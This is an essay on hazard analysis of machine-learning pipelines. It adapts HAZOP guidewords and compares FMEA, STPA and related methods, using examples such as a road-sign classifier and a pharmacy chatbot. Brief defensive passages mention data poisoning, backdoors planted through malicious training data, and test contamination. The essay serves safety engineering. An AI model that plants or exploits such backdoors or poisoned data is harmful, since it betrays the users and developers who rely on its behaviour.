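# Guideword hazard analysis of the machine-learning development pipeline

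## Guidewords, the training pipeline and the reason for joining them

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a structured search for hazards in a planned or existing process. A small team examines the design one part at a time and asks how each part could deviate from what its designers intended. Short prompts called guidewords, such as NO, MORE or REVERSE, guide the questions. The method comes from the chemical industry, and engineers have since applied it to oil drilling, control software and written operating procedures. Some now apply it to machine learning.

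People who worry about machine learning usually worry about the trained model, a program whose behaviour comes from data rather than from instructions written by a programmer. HAZOP needs designed parts with stated purposes, which the model lacks but the process that produces it has. The analysis therefore examines the pipeline, which is the sequence of stages that produces and releases the model, from the first request for data to the monitoring of the model in use.

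### How a HAZOP works

HAZOP began at Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), a British company, during the design of a phenol plant. *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow* (Crawley, 2018) dates the start to 1964, while *HAZOP* (Rausand, 2005) gives 1963. ICI was scaling up its plants quickly, and some performed badly. By Crawley's account, one took about three years to reach full capacity, and the company abandoned another within six months of starting it up. Its engineers borrowed from method study, a technique for questioning each step of a job, and tested the resulting method on a boiler plant in 1968. HAZOP became standard practice after 1974, when an explosion at Flixborough in England killed 28 people. The plant's operators had installed a bypass pipe without fully assessing the change, and *Experimental methods in chemical engineering* (Mocellin, De Tommaso and colleagues, 2022) argues that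 a proper review of that change would almost certainly have prevented the disaster. The current international guide is the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016).

The New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) describes a team of about five to eight people. The chair knows HAZOP well and is independent of the plant's operator. The team also includes the engineers who designed the process, its electrical systems and its instruments, and the manager who will run the plant. At least one of them must have authority to change the design. A secretary keeps the record. Crawley wants the chair to hold back any hazard he or she has already spotted, because a team that is given answers loses the motivation to look for them. The chair should also watch for a raised eyebrow from a member who disagrees but keeps quiet.

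The team first divides the plant into nodes. A node may be a length of pipe, a vessel or one step of a procedure, and Mocellin and colleagues require that its intended function can be adequately defined. The designer then states the node's design intent, for instance that a pipe should carry waste kerosene to a distillation column at a set rate. Parameters are the properties of the node that can go wrong, such as flow, pressure, temperature or composition. The team pairs a guideword with a parameter to produce a deviation, such as "more flow" from MORE and flow, and asks what could cause it.

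Mocellin and colleagues list eleven guidewords for the process industry.

| Guideword | Meaning | Example in a chemical plant |
|---|---|---|
| NO | No part of the intent happens | No flow |
| MORE | A quantity is too high | Higher temperature |
| LESS | A quantity is too low | Lower flow rate |
| AS WELL AS | The intent happens and so does something else | Impurities in the fluid |
| PART OF | Only some of the intent happens | Only part of the fluid transfers |
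| REVERSE | The logical opposite happens | Fluid runs backwards through a pipe |
| OTHER THAN | Something different happens instead | The wrong material arrives |
| EARLY | Too soon by the clock | Heating starts an hour ahead of schedule |
| LATE | Too late by the clock | Heating starts an hour behind schedule |
| BEFORE | Too soon in the sequence | Heating precedes mixing when it should follow |
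| AFTER | Too late in the sequence | Heating follows mixing when it should precede |

The list has both EARLY and BEFORE because a step can happen at the right time by the clock and still come in the wrong order. Many pairings of guideword and parameter are meaningless, such as REVERSE with temperature, and a sensible team drops them in advance. Crawley gives a matrix for drilling pipework with 15 parameters and seven guidewords, and only about 40 of its 105 cells have an entry.

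For each remaining deviation, the team records on a worksheet the possible causes, the consequences and any existing safeguard, such as an alarm or a relief valve. If the safeguards look too weak, the team adds an action and the name of the person responsible for it. Meetings are for finding problems, and the New South Wales Department of Planning advises teams to solve them later so that one difficulty does not hold up the rest of the study. The department also lets teams record only the deviations that need attention, provided that they keep a record of existing safeguards so that nobody later removes one without knowing why it is there. This saves the secretary a good deal of work, but a later reader cannot tell which other deviations the team considered and dismissed.

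### A deviation from a refinery

The New South Wales Department of Planning illustrates the procedure with an invented refinery that recovers kerosene from waste solvent. The refinery boils the solvent in a distillation column. The vapour passes to a condenser, where cooling water turns it back into liquid, and a vent on the condenser lets out any gas that will not condense.

In one example, the node is the condenser and the parameter is flow. The intent is that vapour comes in from the column and surplus gas leaves through the vent. Using the guideword REVERSE, the team asks whether gas could flow the other way. It could, because after a shutdown the column and condenser cool, the pressure inside them drops, and air comes in through the vent. The air can corrode the column or, worse, mix with kerosene vapour and form a mixture that could explode at the next start-up. The worksheet lists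 no safeguards, and the team recommends that the design engineer consider a nitrogen purge. A more detailed analysis after the meetings leads to the choice of a continuous bleed of nitrogen into the condenser or the column during shutdown, which keeps the air out.

Going through every guideword is tedious, but it helps the team find deviations that are easy to overlook, such as backward flow through a vent in a plant that has already stopped. Such a team would think of a blocked pipe without a guideword. Other rows reveal no problem. For example, too little flow in the feed pipe raises the temperature in the column, but the heating system can cope, so the entry closes with "Not a problem".

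### Flows and procedures

The air gets in during shutdown, but Crawley explains that ICI devised HAZOP to examine the steady state of large continuous plants. In that state, the correct values for quantities such as the flow through a pipe stay constant, whereas they change during startup and shutdown. *Performing HAZOP of Startup/Shutdown Procedures* (2013), a conference paper, reports that about 65% of process-safety incidents occur during those two phases, although most risk assessments concentrate on normal running.

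A batch process takes a fixed quantity of material through a series of steps, and the correct temperature or flow depends on which step the plant has reached. Crawley complains that teams in the 1980s tended to treat batch plants like continuous ones and so missed many possible outcomes. He says each step needs to be analyzed as a separate action, with its own guidewords and parameters.

Rausand sets out a variant that does this, the procedure HAZOP. The team breaks the procedure into steps, writes down each step's intention and boundary conditions, and applies the guidewords to both. The node is now an instruction. The IEC standard permits this because a "part", its word for a node, can be a piece of hardware or a step in a sequence, as the consultancy Primatech (2017) notes. Suppose the instruction is to add a catalyst once the mixture has cooled. BEFORE means the catalyst goes into a hot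 mixture, PART OF means only half the dose goes in, and OTHER THAN means the contents of the wrong drum go in. The causes also change, and Mocellin and colleagues trace them mostly to human factors, including badly written procedures and too many nuisance alarms.

A training run is much closer to a batch process than to a continuous one. It takes a finite body of data through ordered steps, each of which changes what the next receives, and it ends with a product. The order of the steps matters as well as the quantities. For example, if engineers split their data into a training set and a test set and only then remove duplicates within each, copies of the same example can remain in both sets, and the test then rewards memorization. The guideword for this deviation is AFTER, because the engineers did every step but removed duplicates after the split instead of before it.

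The likeness is imperfect because the older style of question, meant for continuous processes, suits some parts of the pipeline. In the middle of a training run, the computer repeats the same small adjustment many thousands of times, and the quantities that engineers watch can drift much as a temperature does. Monitoring a released model also continues for as long as people use it.

### The premise

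HAZOP assumes that a problem can arise only when something deviates from the design intent, as Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues (2022) state explicitly in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*. This is reasonable for a refinery, because its designers understand distillation and have grounds for believing that a plant that runs to specification is safe. The assumption also limits the work, since a node that does what it should needs no row in the worksheet.

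The guideword method gives less help when the intent itself is wrong. Crawley describes a drain valve with a closing spring so strong that the process pressure could not open it, so the oil it was meant to release did not drain. The valve was sound in theory but wrongly specified, and neither fact could be seen from its symbol on the plant diagram. A team could in principle have found the fault through NO flow, but only if someone had thought about the spring. A study can catch a bad intent, and Crawley also reports a HAZOP of a written procedure in which the team concluded that the procedure was dangerous as it stood. That depends on somebody in the room noticing, because none of the eleven guidewords is a prompt to check whether the intent is a good one.

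Even where the premise holds, a team may miss important deviations. Mocellin and colleagues warn that nothing guarantees a team will find them all, and that the formal structure can make a study feel more thorough than it is.

### What each stage of the pipeline hands to the next

*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) divides the pipeline into four stages. One of its examples, a model that classifies British road signs for a self-driving car, is convenient to follow through the stages.

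The first stage, data management, turns the requirements for the model into data. Those requirements derive from the requirements for the car. Engineers collect samples, add others where collection would be too costly or dangerous, clean and label the data, and analyse it to see what is missing. The stage produces a training set for the second stage and a separate verification set for the third.

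The second stage is model learning. Engineers choose a type of model, a loss function (the formula that measures how wrong the model's answers are) and the settings of the training algorithm. They may start from an existing model instead of an untrained one. Training then adjusts the model to reduce the loss. If the model performs well enough, it moves to the next stage. Otherwise, the engineers return to data management for more or better data.

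In model verification, engineers test the model on the verification set, which was not used in training. They may also try to prove mathematically that the model has a required property. This stage produces a verification result. If the result is poor, engineers return to either of the earlier stages. Otherwise, the model moves to the fourth stage, deployment, where engineers build it into the car alongside conventional software, monitor it and update it. Data from the road can be used in a new round of data management.

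The return paths deserve as much attention from a HAZOP team as the forward steps. Each time engineers adjust the training after a failed test, they learn something about the verification set. After enough rounds they have fitted the model to that set as well, and a good score on it no longer shows how well the model will perform on new signs.

### Why stages make better nodes than layers

Someone who has just seen a refinery diagram might prefer to apply the guidewords to the model itself. A neural network consists of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, and passes a new list on. A diagram of the network therefore looks like a diagram of a plant, with layers in place of equipment and numbers flowing between them.

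A node in a guideword analysis needs an intended function that someone can define. Engineers choose the number and size of a network's layers, but training determines what each layer does, and nobody specifies what the ninth layer should do with a picture of a stop sign. An analyst who proposes "MORE activity in layer nine" therefore has no intended level to compare it with. The nearest thing the network has to a design intent is its data, which Ashmore and colleagues describe as encoding the requirements that the model should embody, and the data are part of the pipeline.

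Each stage of the pipeline has an owner, an input, an output and a purpose. For example, whoever ordered the labels for road signs can say what a label should record. An analyst can compare the finished labels with that description and ask what happens if some are missing, if they are wrong, or if they follow last year's rules.

In their analysis of an underwater vehicle, Qi and colleagues examine the inside of the network as well as the pipeline, with nodes such as "feature extracting" and "object detection". These names fairly describe what a block of layers contributes. But when there is a deviation at that level, an analyst can say little more than that the features were bad, because no document specifies what good features would have been. Still, Qi and colleagues have a good reason for looking inside the network, which is that the model may not perform as expected even after a thorough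 analysis of the development process.

### The safety case

Developers of safety-critical systems often have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The use is part of the claim, so a safety case for a road-sign model in Britain does not cover its use in Japan. The evidence may include test results, analyses and records of the work, and the argument has to explain why it supports the claim. Ashmore and colleagues use the term "assurance case" and ask for evidence thorough enough to explain why people can trust the system in its intended application.

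A HAZOP worksheet can serve as such evidence. For a refinery, the worksheet supports claims about the plant directly, because the team examined the parts that will run, such as a condenser that could fill with air. A team that studies a training pipeline examines the process that produces a model in order to support a claim about the model itself. By the time a car meets a road sign, labelling and training are over, and the car's decision depends on the model they produced. An analysis that covers the whole pipeline may therefore not cover the model.

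## Choosing a method: four published ways to analyse the pipeline

Since 2022, researchers have published four approaches that apply an established form of hazard analysis to machine learning, so a team analysing a training pipeline does not have to adapt the chemical industry's guidewords unaided. One of them, HILLS, is a guideword analysis with nodes and deviations, as in a HAZOP. The other three are based on two related methods, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA). In FMEA, a team lists the parts of a product and works out how each could fail, why, and with what effect. A process FMEA does the same for the steps of a process. In STPA, the team draws a model of who controls what and looks for control actions that would be unsafe.

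All of these methods depend on a list of nodes, steps or control actions that the team draws up near the start. Even a careful team can easily miss a fault in something that is not on the list.

### Guidewords on three levels

HILLS is a hierarchical HAZOP-like method for learning-enabled systems, which are machines with machine-learning components. Qi and colleagues illustrate it with their underwater vehicle, which must find a dock and steer into it. YOLO, an object-detection network, locates the dock from the vehicle's camera images, and the vehicle uses that location to plan its path.

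The analysts work down through three levels. The system level covers the vehicle in operation, the ML-lifecycle level covers the development of the network, and the inner-ML level covers the network's layers. Qi and colleagues assume that problems are easier to fix at a higher level, so a team that has dealt with every hazard at the first two levels can skip the third. Qi and colleagues use eleven nodes across the three levels.

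| Level | Nodes |
|---|---|
| System | User; hardware components; data transmission |
| ML lifecycle | Data collection; labelling; data preprocessing; hyperparameter setting; model deployment; localisation |
| Inner ML | Feature extracting; object detection |

The ML-lifecycle nodes come closest to a pipeline, but none covers the training run or evaluation. They do include localisation, although it happens in the water once the vehicle is in use. Suppose a training run crashes and an engineer restarts it from an out-of-date copy of the network. The data are correct, and so are the hyperparameters, the settings engineers choose before training starts, such as how far each training step may change the network. The worksheet has no row for the mistake. Qi and colleagues treat the choice of nodes as specific to each system, so another team could add nodes for training and evaluation.

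Qi and colleagues give three of the old guidewords new meanings at the ML-lifecycle level. LESS and MORE refer to amounts of data instead of volumes of fluid, and PART OF means an incomplete structure, definition or setting. They also add five guidewords. WRONG means a wrong setting or data value. INVALID means a data value or flow that may conflict with other components, and INCOMPLETE means that part of a value is missing. PERTURBED means data that an outside attacker has altered, and INCAPABLE means data that nobody can label.

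PERTURBED is a useful addition because a team used to looking for accidents may not think of sabotage. INCAPABLE is narrow but practical, since any large collection of road photographs will contain signs too blurred to read, and the labellers need to know what to do with them. WRONG is less helpful because a team considering a "wrong label" still has to think of the ways a label can be wrong, whereas a guideword such as REVERSE suggests a particular kind of error. None of the eight words concerns time or order, but a team could bring back EARLY or AFTER, since Qi and colleagues expect most of the standard guidewords to remain usable.

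The following rows come from the worksheet for the ML-lifecycle level.

| Node | Deviation | Latent hazard or threat | Cause | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Wrong label | Low prediction accuracy | A labeller's mistake | Sanity check of the labels |
| Labelling | Incapable label | Low prediction accuracy | Incomplete data | Sanity check of the labels |
| Data collection | Attacked | Data poisoning | Contaminated input data | Detection based on where the data came from |
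| Data preprocessing | Part of data washing | Incorrect data ranges | Incomplete cleaning | Consistency check, for example on the range of values |
| Hyperparameter setting | Wrong setting | Inappropriate hyperparameter | A user's mistake | Sanity check of the hyperparameter |

A wrong label cannot sink a vehicle by itself, so Qi and colleagues use the term "latent hazard" for what analysts find below the system level, where no hardware is involved and nothing can lead directly to an accident. The term is a good one, but the rows leave much to be worked out. "Low prediction accuracy" appears as the result of two different deviations, and the row does not indicate which objects the network will get wrong. That matters because mistaking the dock for a rock would have very different consequences from mistaking a rock for the dock.

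The worksheet's second mitigation for wrong labels is to keep the classifier's reliability for critical objects above a set level. This is a test of the finished network, and it works only if the labels in the test set are free of the same mistakes. Because the analysis has no node for evaluation, it contains no prompt to check those labels.

Analysts connect the levels by looking for shared guidewords. "No localisation" at the ML-lifecycle level might explain "no action" at the system level, where a vehicle that takes no action drifts off course in the current. Qi and colleagues concede that the choice of guidewords is subjective and that this way of linking levels works only when experts happen to choose identical words. They also sketch a Bayesian network, a diagram that connects causes, threats and mitigations by probabilities, but its probabilities are illustrative. The evidence for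 HILLS comes from this one vehicle. Qi and colleagues report no repeat of the analysis by a second team and no comparison with faults that occurred during the vehicle's development.

### Failure modes for each step

Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, in *Introducing The ML FMEA* (2025), apply process FMEA to the whole pipeline. Most of them work at Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving vehicles, and one is at TÜV Rheinland, a testing and certification company. They treat machine-learning development much as a car maker treats a production line, with the model as the product. Their pipeline has eleven steps:

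1. Request the data
2. Gather them
3. Import them into one store
4. Check their quality
5. Clean and transform them (preprocessing)
6. Train the model
7. Adjust its settings
8. Examine its performance
9. Deploy it
10. Test it on unseen data
11. Study how it performs in use

The list is finer than that of HILLS, and it includes both training and evaluation. Torc's *The ML FMEA Virtual Event* (2025), an online talk, explains the order of work. A team first states what value a step adds. It then lists the ways the step could fail to add that value, looks for the causes, and connects each cause to a known good practice. The statement of value serves the same purpose as a design intent in a HAZOP. The team also scores each failure for severity, likelihood and ease of detection, so it can deal with the worst first.

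The paper describes 37 potential failures, three for most steps and six for deployment. Some concern timing: if a request for data goes out late, the team may train its model on pictures from the wrong season. Others concern the sensors. For example, if the clocks of a camera and a radar are out of sync, the data show a car in two places at once. One of the deployment failures is a model that keeps learning while in use and picks up something nobody has tested.

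Each row also has a space for a guideword, as in many ordinary FMEA templates. The paper gives three examples from the preprocessing step.

| Guideword | Failure mode | Cause | Good practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | Insufficient data preprocessing | Poor handling of missing values | Standardise data cleaning |
| Incorrect | Insufficient data preprocessing | Incorrect normalisation or scaling | Automate feature engineering |
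| Too little | Insufficient data preprocessing | Inadequate feature engineering | Document transformations |

Normalisation and scaling put different quantities on a common scale, and feature engineering is choosing or constructing the inputs the model learns from. All three guidewords lead to the same failure mode, so here they serve to sort the causes. In a HAZOP, each guideword would give its own deviation, and a team would not record wrongly scaled data as too little preprocessing. The remedies also match the causes only loosely. A record of the transformations helps an engineer trace a fault afterwards, but it does not improve poor features.

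The larger difference from HAZOP is that Schmitt and colleagues have already filled in the template with steps, failure modes, causes and good practices. They have released it as open source for other teams to adapt. This saves time and gives developers and safety assessors a common vocabulary. However, a team with a long list of prepared failures may check those and stop. Crawley saw the same risk in a HAZOP chair who gives out answers. At the event, Schmitt and colleagues said that the method was not a complete solution for "unknown unknowns", hazards that nobody has yet thought of.

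The eleven steps do not include labelling, and the paper mentions cleaning labels only in passing, as a healthcare example under preprocessing. Yet at the event, one of the authors used labelling to argue for the method. He said that a team that finds a weakness in its model may decide to improve the training data, even though the data are right and the problem is a systematic error by the annotators. With the template of the time, that team would have had to look for the error under some other step.

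*The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) fills this gap with a new stage for constructing the ground truth (the answers a model should learn to give) or the reward signal (the score that guides a model when it learns by trial and error). It also adds a "Step Zero", in which the team defines the problem and analyses the hazards of the complete system. The first version left much of this to other documents. Torc explained in 2025 that severity scores have to come from a system-level analysis, because nobody can say how bad a mislabelled sign is without knowing what the car will do in response. In Step Zero, the team can also ask whether the model's purpose is right, which none of the usual guidewords prompts it to do.

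The 2026 paper also replaces the traditional scoring criteria, which proved ambiguous when teams applied them to machine learning. One possible reason is that a factory can estimate likelihood from defects per thousand parts, but a team that trains one large model has no such number.

The case for ML FMEA is stronger than when it was first published. In 2025 the authors called their paper "really conceptual" and had been working on a trial at Torc for several months. The later paper shows the new stages applied to autonomous vehicles and a humanoid robot. Its abstract calls the method proven, but it gives no figure for the faults the method caught or missed.

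### Developers as controllers

STPA treats an accident as a failure of control. A controller, which can be a person, a team or a program, acts on something and receives feedback about the result. The analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent and then draw a diagram of the controllers, their actions and the feedback. For each action, they consider four possibilities:

- The controller does not take the action when safety requires it.
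- The controller takes the action and causes a hazard by doing so.
- The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The action goes on for too long or stops too soon.

The analysts then look for scenarios that could lead to each unsafe action and write safety requirements to prevent them. The four prompts overlap with guidewords such as NO, EARLY and AFTER, but the analysts apply them to somebody's actions rather than to a property of a node.

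STPA allows analysts to draw the developers of a model as controllers, but few have done so. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveys 31 papers that combine STPA with machine learning or autonomous systems, selected from 144 search results. All 31 model the system in operation, but according to the survey's table, only two also model its development. Those two, from 2018 and 2020, deal with autonomous vehicles and cover security as well as safety. Analysts who model only operation can record that a car may misread a sign, but they have no controller to whom they could attribute bad labels.

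The same paper proposes a remedy called DeepSTPA, which extends the control diagram back through data preparation, training and evaluation, where the developers are the controllers, and down into the layers of the network. The example is a car's emergency braking system, controlled by a network that learns by trial and error in simulation. Since this learning does not start from a fixed set of data, the first stage becomes "environment preparation", in which a developer writes the reward function and the simulated driving scenarios. The losses to prevent are damage to the car, damage to its surroundings and injury to people.

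Qi and colleagues describe five unsafe control actions.

| Label | Where it occurs | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|---|
| UCA-1 | Environment preparation | The developer designs an incomplete reward function |
| UCA-2 | Training | The developer chooses a wrong hyperparameter |
| UCA-3 | Operation | The braking component does not give the correct signal |
| UCA-4 | Inside the network | A layer scans the image too coarsely and extracts too little information |
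| UCA-5 | Inside the network | The network's estimate of the best action's value differs from the true maximum |

An ordinary STPA would find UCA-3, because the braking component appears in any diagram of the car. The best argument for the method is that an ordinary STPA would miss UCA-1. A developer might reward the network for avoiding collisions but forget a secondary goal, such as not braking hard when the motorway ahead is empty and a lorry is behind. The network would then learn the wrong behaviour even if the simulator, the training and the car all worked correctly.

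The extension into the layers is less convincing. The coarseness of the scan in UCA-4 is a setting that a developer chooses, so it could be grouped with UCA-2. UCA-5 describes wrong estimates that the network learned in training, rather than an action anyone chose. The suggested causes are general, such as poor generalisation and rewards that are too rare, and so are the remedies, which include varying the training data and replaying past experience. Most engineers in the field would have known of these causes and remedies without an analysis.

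Qi and colleagues compare DeepSTPA with ordinary STPA on six attributes, using their own ratings. They rate DeepSTPA as comprehensive in identifying hazards and causes, and STPA as partial. They acknowledge that this is unsurprising, because a diagram with more control actions will yield more unsafe ones. They also rate DeepSTPA as high in cost and difficulty, and STPA as low in both. The paper doesn't report how many hours each method took or how many hazards each found.

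### FMEA and STPA on the same pipeline

A fairer comparison needs the same people to apply both FMEA and STPA to the same pipeline. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) did this in *Beyond the ML Model* for text-to-image models, which produce pictures from written descriptions. They were looking for social and ethical harms, which neither method was designed to find. Earlier interviews gave some reason to expect the methods to help. A team that included Kroll, Moon and Rostamzadeh (2022) asked 30 industry practitioners for their first reactions to both, and concluded that the methods could give this kind of assessment a suitable structure.

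The analysts held workshops with 15 artists who used text-to-image models, interviewed eight people who developed or evaluated them, and read published documentation. They did not examine a particular model. They applied both methods unaltered to three stages: the preparation of the training data, the integration of the model into a product with one filter for the user's text and another for the finished image, and a film-maker's use of the product to draw up a storyboard for a client.

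| Stage | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Integrating the model into a product | 14 | 16 |
| Using the product | 11 | 9 |

Each column happens to add up to 47. The FMEA covered three of the seven steps in the film-maker's work in the third stage, and the STPA covered four of six control actions in the first stage. The authors describe the work as a proof of concept and do not claim that the lists are complete. The kinds of problem each method revealed are more informative than the totals.

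For the training data, the FMEA covered six filtering steps taken from the documentation of a published model, including the removal of sensitive records and of text that is not in English. The analysts considered whether each filter might fail completely, work only partly, go too far or do something unintended. These prompts are close to NO, PART OF, MORE and OTHER THAN. If the filter for sensitive records works only partly, the model may later reproduce private information. If it goes too far, too little data may remain for training. The most interesting finding was that the language filter might remove English words that are new or that only certain social groups use. The model would then serve artists from those groups badly, a problem that Rismani and colleagues had not seen described before.

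The STPA also revealed the problem with new words, as well as one that the FMEA had not. The team responsible for ethical and legal requirements might deliver them too late for the product team to build the filters. In the second stage, the analysts noticed that the product team never saw the results of the filter on finished images, so it could not learn from them. An analyst who goes through the filters one at a time is unlikely to notice the late requirements or the missing results, because both problems arise in what teams pass to each other.

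This does not quite show that STPA is the better method for such problems. The FMEA left out the late requirements because its list of steps started with the first filter. If "set the requirements" had been a step, "too late" would have been an obvious way for it to fail. ML FMEA begins with data requests and lists lateness among their failures. An STPA diagram makes it harder to forget the people who issue requirements, because it has to show someone at the top, but an FMEA team with a good enough list of steps can find the same problems.

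The study also gives the only figure for working time for any of the four approaches. The lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each method at each stage, or 60 to 72 hours for the six analyses. That excludes the workshops, the interviews and the comments of three colleagues. A company analysing its own pipeline would need less time to gather information but would probably need more people to take part.

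In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) then chose STPA and turned it into PHASE (process-oriented hazard analysis for AI systems), a guideline for people with no training in the subject. They based it on three cases: a system that warns of sepsis in premature babies, a program that sets insulin doses for people with diabetes, and the film-maker's storyboard. For each case they drew three control diagrams, covering different parts of development and use.

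The unsafe control actions were of three main types: malfunctions, such as a pump that does not release enough insulin; poor design decisions or misuse; and failures of communication, as when developers receive the wrong safety requirements. The sepsis case includes an example of a poor decision. The system should warn clinicians before they suspect sepsis, but if the people who prepare the data include measurements that already reflect a clinician's suspicion, the model can learn to repeat the suspicion instead of anticipating it. Such a model would do well in tests on old records but be of little use on the ward.

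The authors also explain why they hesitated to draw a boundary around the model itself. Developers control its architecture and data but not what it learns, which they sometimes don't understand. STPA needs a controller and HAZOP needs a design intent, and the inside of a trained model has neither.

PHASE represents every relationship as control and feedback, so it does not easily capture informal influence or decisions that people make together. The paper also warns that a poor analysis could give outsiders a false sense of assurance. Four graduate students tried an early draft of PHASE, and their comments led to clearer wording, but the paper does not report how many hazards they found or missed.

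### Comparing the methods

The table sets the approaches side by side, with a separate row for each method that Rismani and colleagues used.

| Method | What the team divides | Prompts | Reported cost | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HILLS | Eleven nodes on three levels | Guidewords, old and new | None given | Training run and evaluation, unless the team adds them |
| ML FMEA | Eleven steps, with two more stages from 2026 | Prepared failure modes and a guideword column | None given | Failures that are not in the template |
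| DeepSTPA | Actions of developers, components and layers | Four types of unsafe action, plus subcategories such as "wrong" and "perturbed" | "High", without hours | Collected and labelled data, in the braking example |
| FMEA of text-to-image models | Filters, models and steps of use | Four types of failure | 10–12 hours per stage | Training, evaluation and delays between teams |
| STPA of text-to-image models, and PHASE | Actions of teams, programs and users | Types of unsafe action | 10–12 hours per stage in 2023 | Joint decisions and informal influence |

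Two faults in the road-sign model illustrate the differences. The first is the late removal of duplicates, which the guideword AFTER covers. The STPA prompt about actions in the wrong order leads to it just as directly. But a team using only the words that HILLS redefines or adds would have to start from "wrong preprocessing" and work out most of the fault themselves. Users of ML FMEA would not have to think of it, because the paper already lists a test set that depends on other data as a cause of false confidence.

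For the second fault, suppose that engineers flip some photographs from left to right to give the model more variety. This is harmless for pictures of cats, but it turns a "keep left" road sign into "keep right" without changing the label. None of the three preprocessing failures in the ML FMEA paper describes this fault. A HAZOP team that applied REVERSE to the content of the images would find it almost immediately. Prepared lists are good for finding mistakes that other people have already made, but guidewords are better when the mistake depends on the particular data and task.

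These invented cases do not show how often any of the methods works. To measure that, researchers would need to count how many real pipeline faults the analysis anticipated, using faults the analysts had not seen, but none of these papers reports doing so. Rismani and colleagues came closest by comparing their results with problems already described in research and the press. This comparison can confirm that a predicted failure is realistic, but it cannot show how many others the analysts missed. Rismani and colleagues say full validation is hard because the analysis predicts failures that have not yet happened, and they ask other researchers to examine the quality of such work.

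Without catch rates, a team has to choose by how well a method suits its pipeline. Guideword analysis is a reasonable first choice if each stage has an owner who can state what the stage should do. The steps of ML FMEA, with the stage for ground truth, are a better starting list than the nodes of HILLS. The team can set aside ML FMEA's prepared failures until after its own session, then use them to check for gaps, so that they don't replace its own search. If several teams or companies pass work to one another, a control diagram is worth the extra hours, because a requirement that arrives late may not appear in any one team's worksheet.

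## Dividing the pipeline into nodes and writing down what each should do

A guideword team has to settle its list of nodes before the first meeting. To do this, it must decide where the pipeline begins and ends, how to treat data and models from outside, how finely to divide the work and how to handle loops.

### An invented example: questions about medicines

Suppose a pharmacy chain wants a language model to answer customers' questions, such as whether ibuprofen is safe to take with blood-pressure tablets. The company starts from an open-weight model, a trained model that anyone can download, and tunes it in two steps.

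In the first step, supervised tuning, pharmacists write 40,000 demonstration answers and engineers train the model to imitate them. In the second step, pharmacists mark the better answer in each of 30,000 pairs from existing chatbots. Engineers use these preference pairs to train a separate reward model, which predicts which answer a pharmacist would prefer. In the third step, reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model to raise its scores. The company then tests the result on 2,000 evaluation prompts kept out of training.

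### Where the pipeline begins and ends

The first node should be the data request, because an analysis that starts when the engineers load the data would miss any fault in what the company asked for. If nobody requested questions about children's doses, every later stage could run perfectly and the model would still have learned little about them. The input to this node is a statement of what the model is for, which has to come from an analysis of the whole service, like the "Step Zero" of ML FMEA.

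The base model is harder to handle because it has its own pipeline. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the open-model ecosystem, instructs the people who catalogue models to list the training methods used in the latest adaptation but not those used for the original model. That rule is sensible for a catalogue, but in a hazard analysis it would exclude everything the pharmacy's model inherits.

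At the other end, the pipeline should continue for as long as the company can do something about the model. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Data Quality Management Guidebook* (2025) sets out eight steps, from planning the data to decommissioning. The pharmacy company keeps the tuned model on its own servers, so it can monitor the model until it withdraws it. If it published the tuned weights, it could not see how other people used them or force anyone to install a correction.

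### Data and models with an unknown history

*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the strongest openly released models typically come without their data, code or training recipes. A company that tunes such a model cannot write an intent for each stage of the original training, because it does not know what the stages were.

The company can still analyse how it handles the base model. The simplest way is to make "starting model" a parameter of the supervised-tuning node, with the intent that engineers use the exact version the company approved. A checksum, which is a short code computed from a file's contents, is enough to confirm this because the code changes if the file does. The worksheet should also list what the company does not know and a checksum cannot show, such as whether the original data contained outdated medical advice.

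Some of these unknowns affect later nodes. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) warn in *Olmo 3* that undisclosed training data may include questions from a published test. If it does, reinforcement learning with meaningless rewards can raise the test score as much as learning with correct ones, so a higher score does not show that the reward was good. The pharmacy company should therefore write its 2,000 evaluation prompts itself instead of copying them from published pharmacy exams. Deliberate tampering is harder to rule out. Ashmore and colleagues note that malicious entries in a data set can give a model a backdoor, which makes it behave as an attacker wishes on particular inputs, and in 2019 they listed detecting backdoors as an open problem.

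Purchased data need similar treatment, although the buyer can at least read a sample. AISI Japan's checkpoints for external data cover whether the source is reliable, whether the data's origin is clear and whether the data contain unlabelled synthetic material. If the company buys customers' questions from a health website, it should put these checks in the collection node.

Guidewords are of little use inside the base model, where a looser technique, the structured what-if checklist, works better. The UK Ministry of Defence's *SWIFT* describes this as a systems-oriented method for cases where a HAZOP is not appropriate. The team could ask "What if the base model learned doses in American units?" without knowing which stage of the original training would have caused this. The company could also choose a fully open base model, such as Apertus or Olmo, and examine its published data and code.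 That takes a lot of work, and it may mean accepting a less capable model.

### How finely to divide the work

A single "train the model" node would cover both supervised tuning and reinforcement learning. Its intent would have to be something like "produce a helpful model", and MORE training could mean either too many passes over the demonstrations or too many rounds of reinforcement learning. These two problems have different causes and remedies, and a team that records them in one row may well address only one.

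The opposite mistake is to give every script its own node. If one script splits the data and the next removes duplicates, the team can easily miss that the duplicates should have been removed before the split, because each script fulfils its intent and neither node covers the order of the steps. A single preprocessing node with "order" as one of its parameters would reveal the error.

Using smaller nodes also takes more time because there are more of them to review. Eight nodes with four parameters each, combined with the eleven standard guidewords, give 352 pairings. If the same share of pairings makes sense as in Crawley's drilling matrix, the team has about 130 to discuss. With forty nodes it would have about 670, and few teams would discuss the last hundred as carefully as the first hundred.

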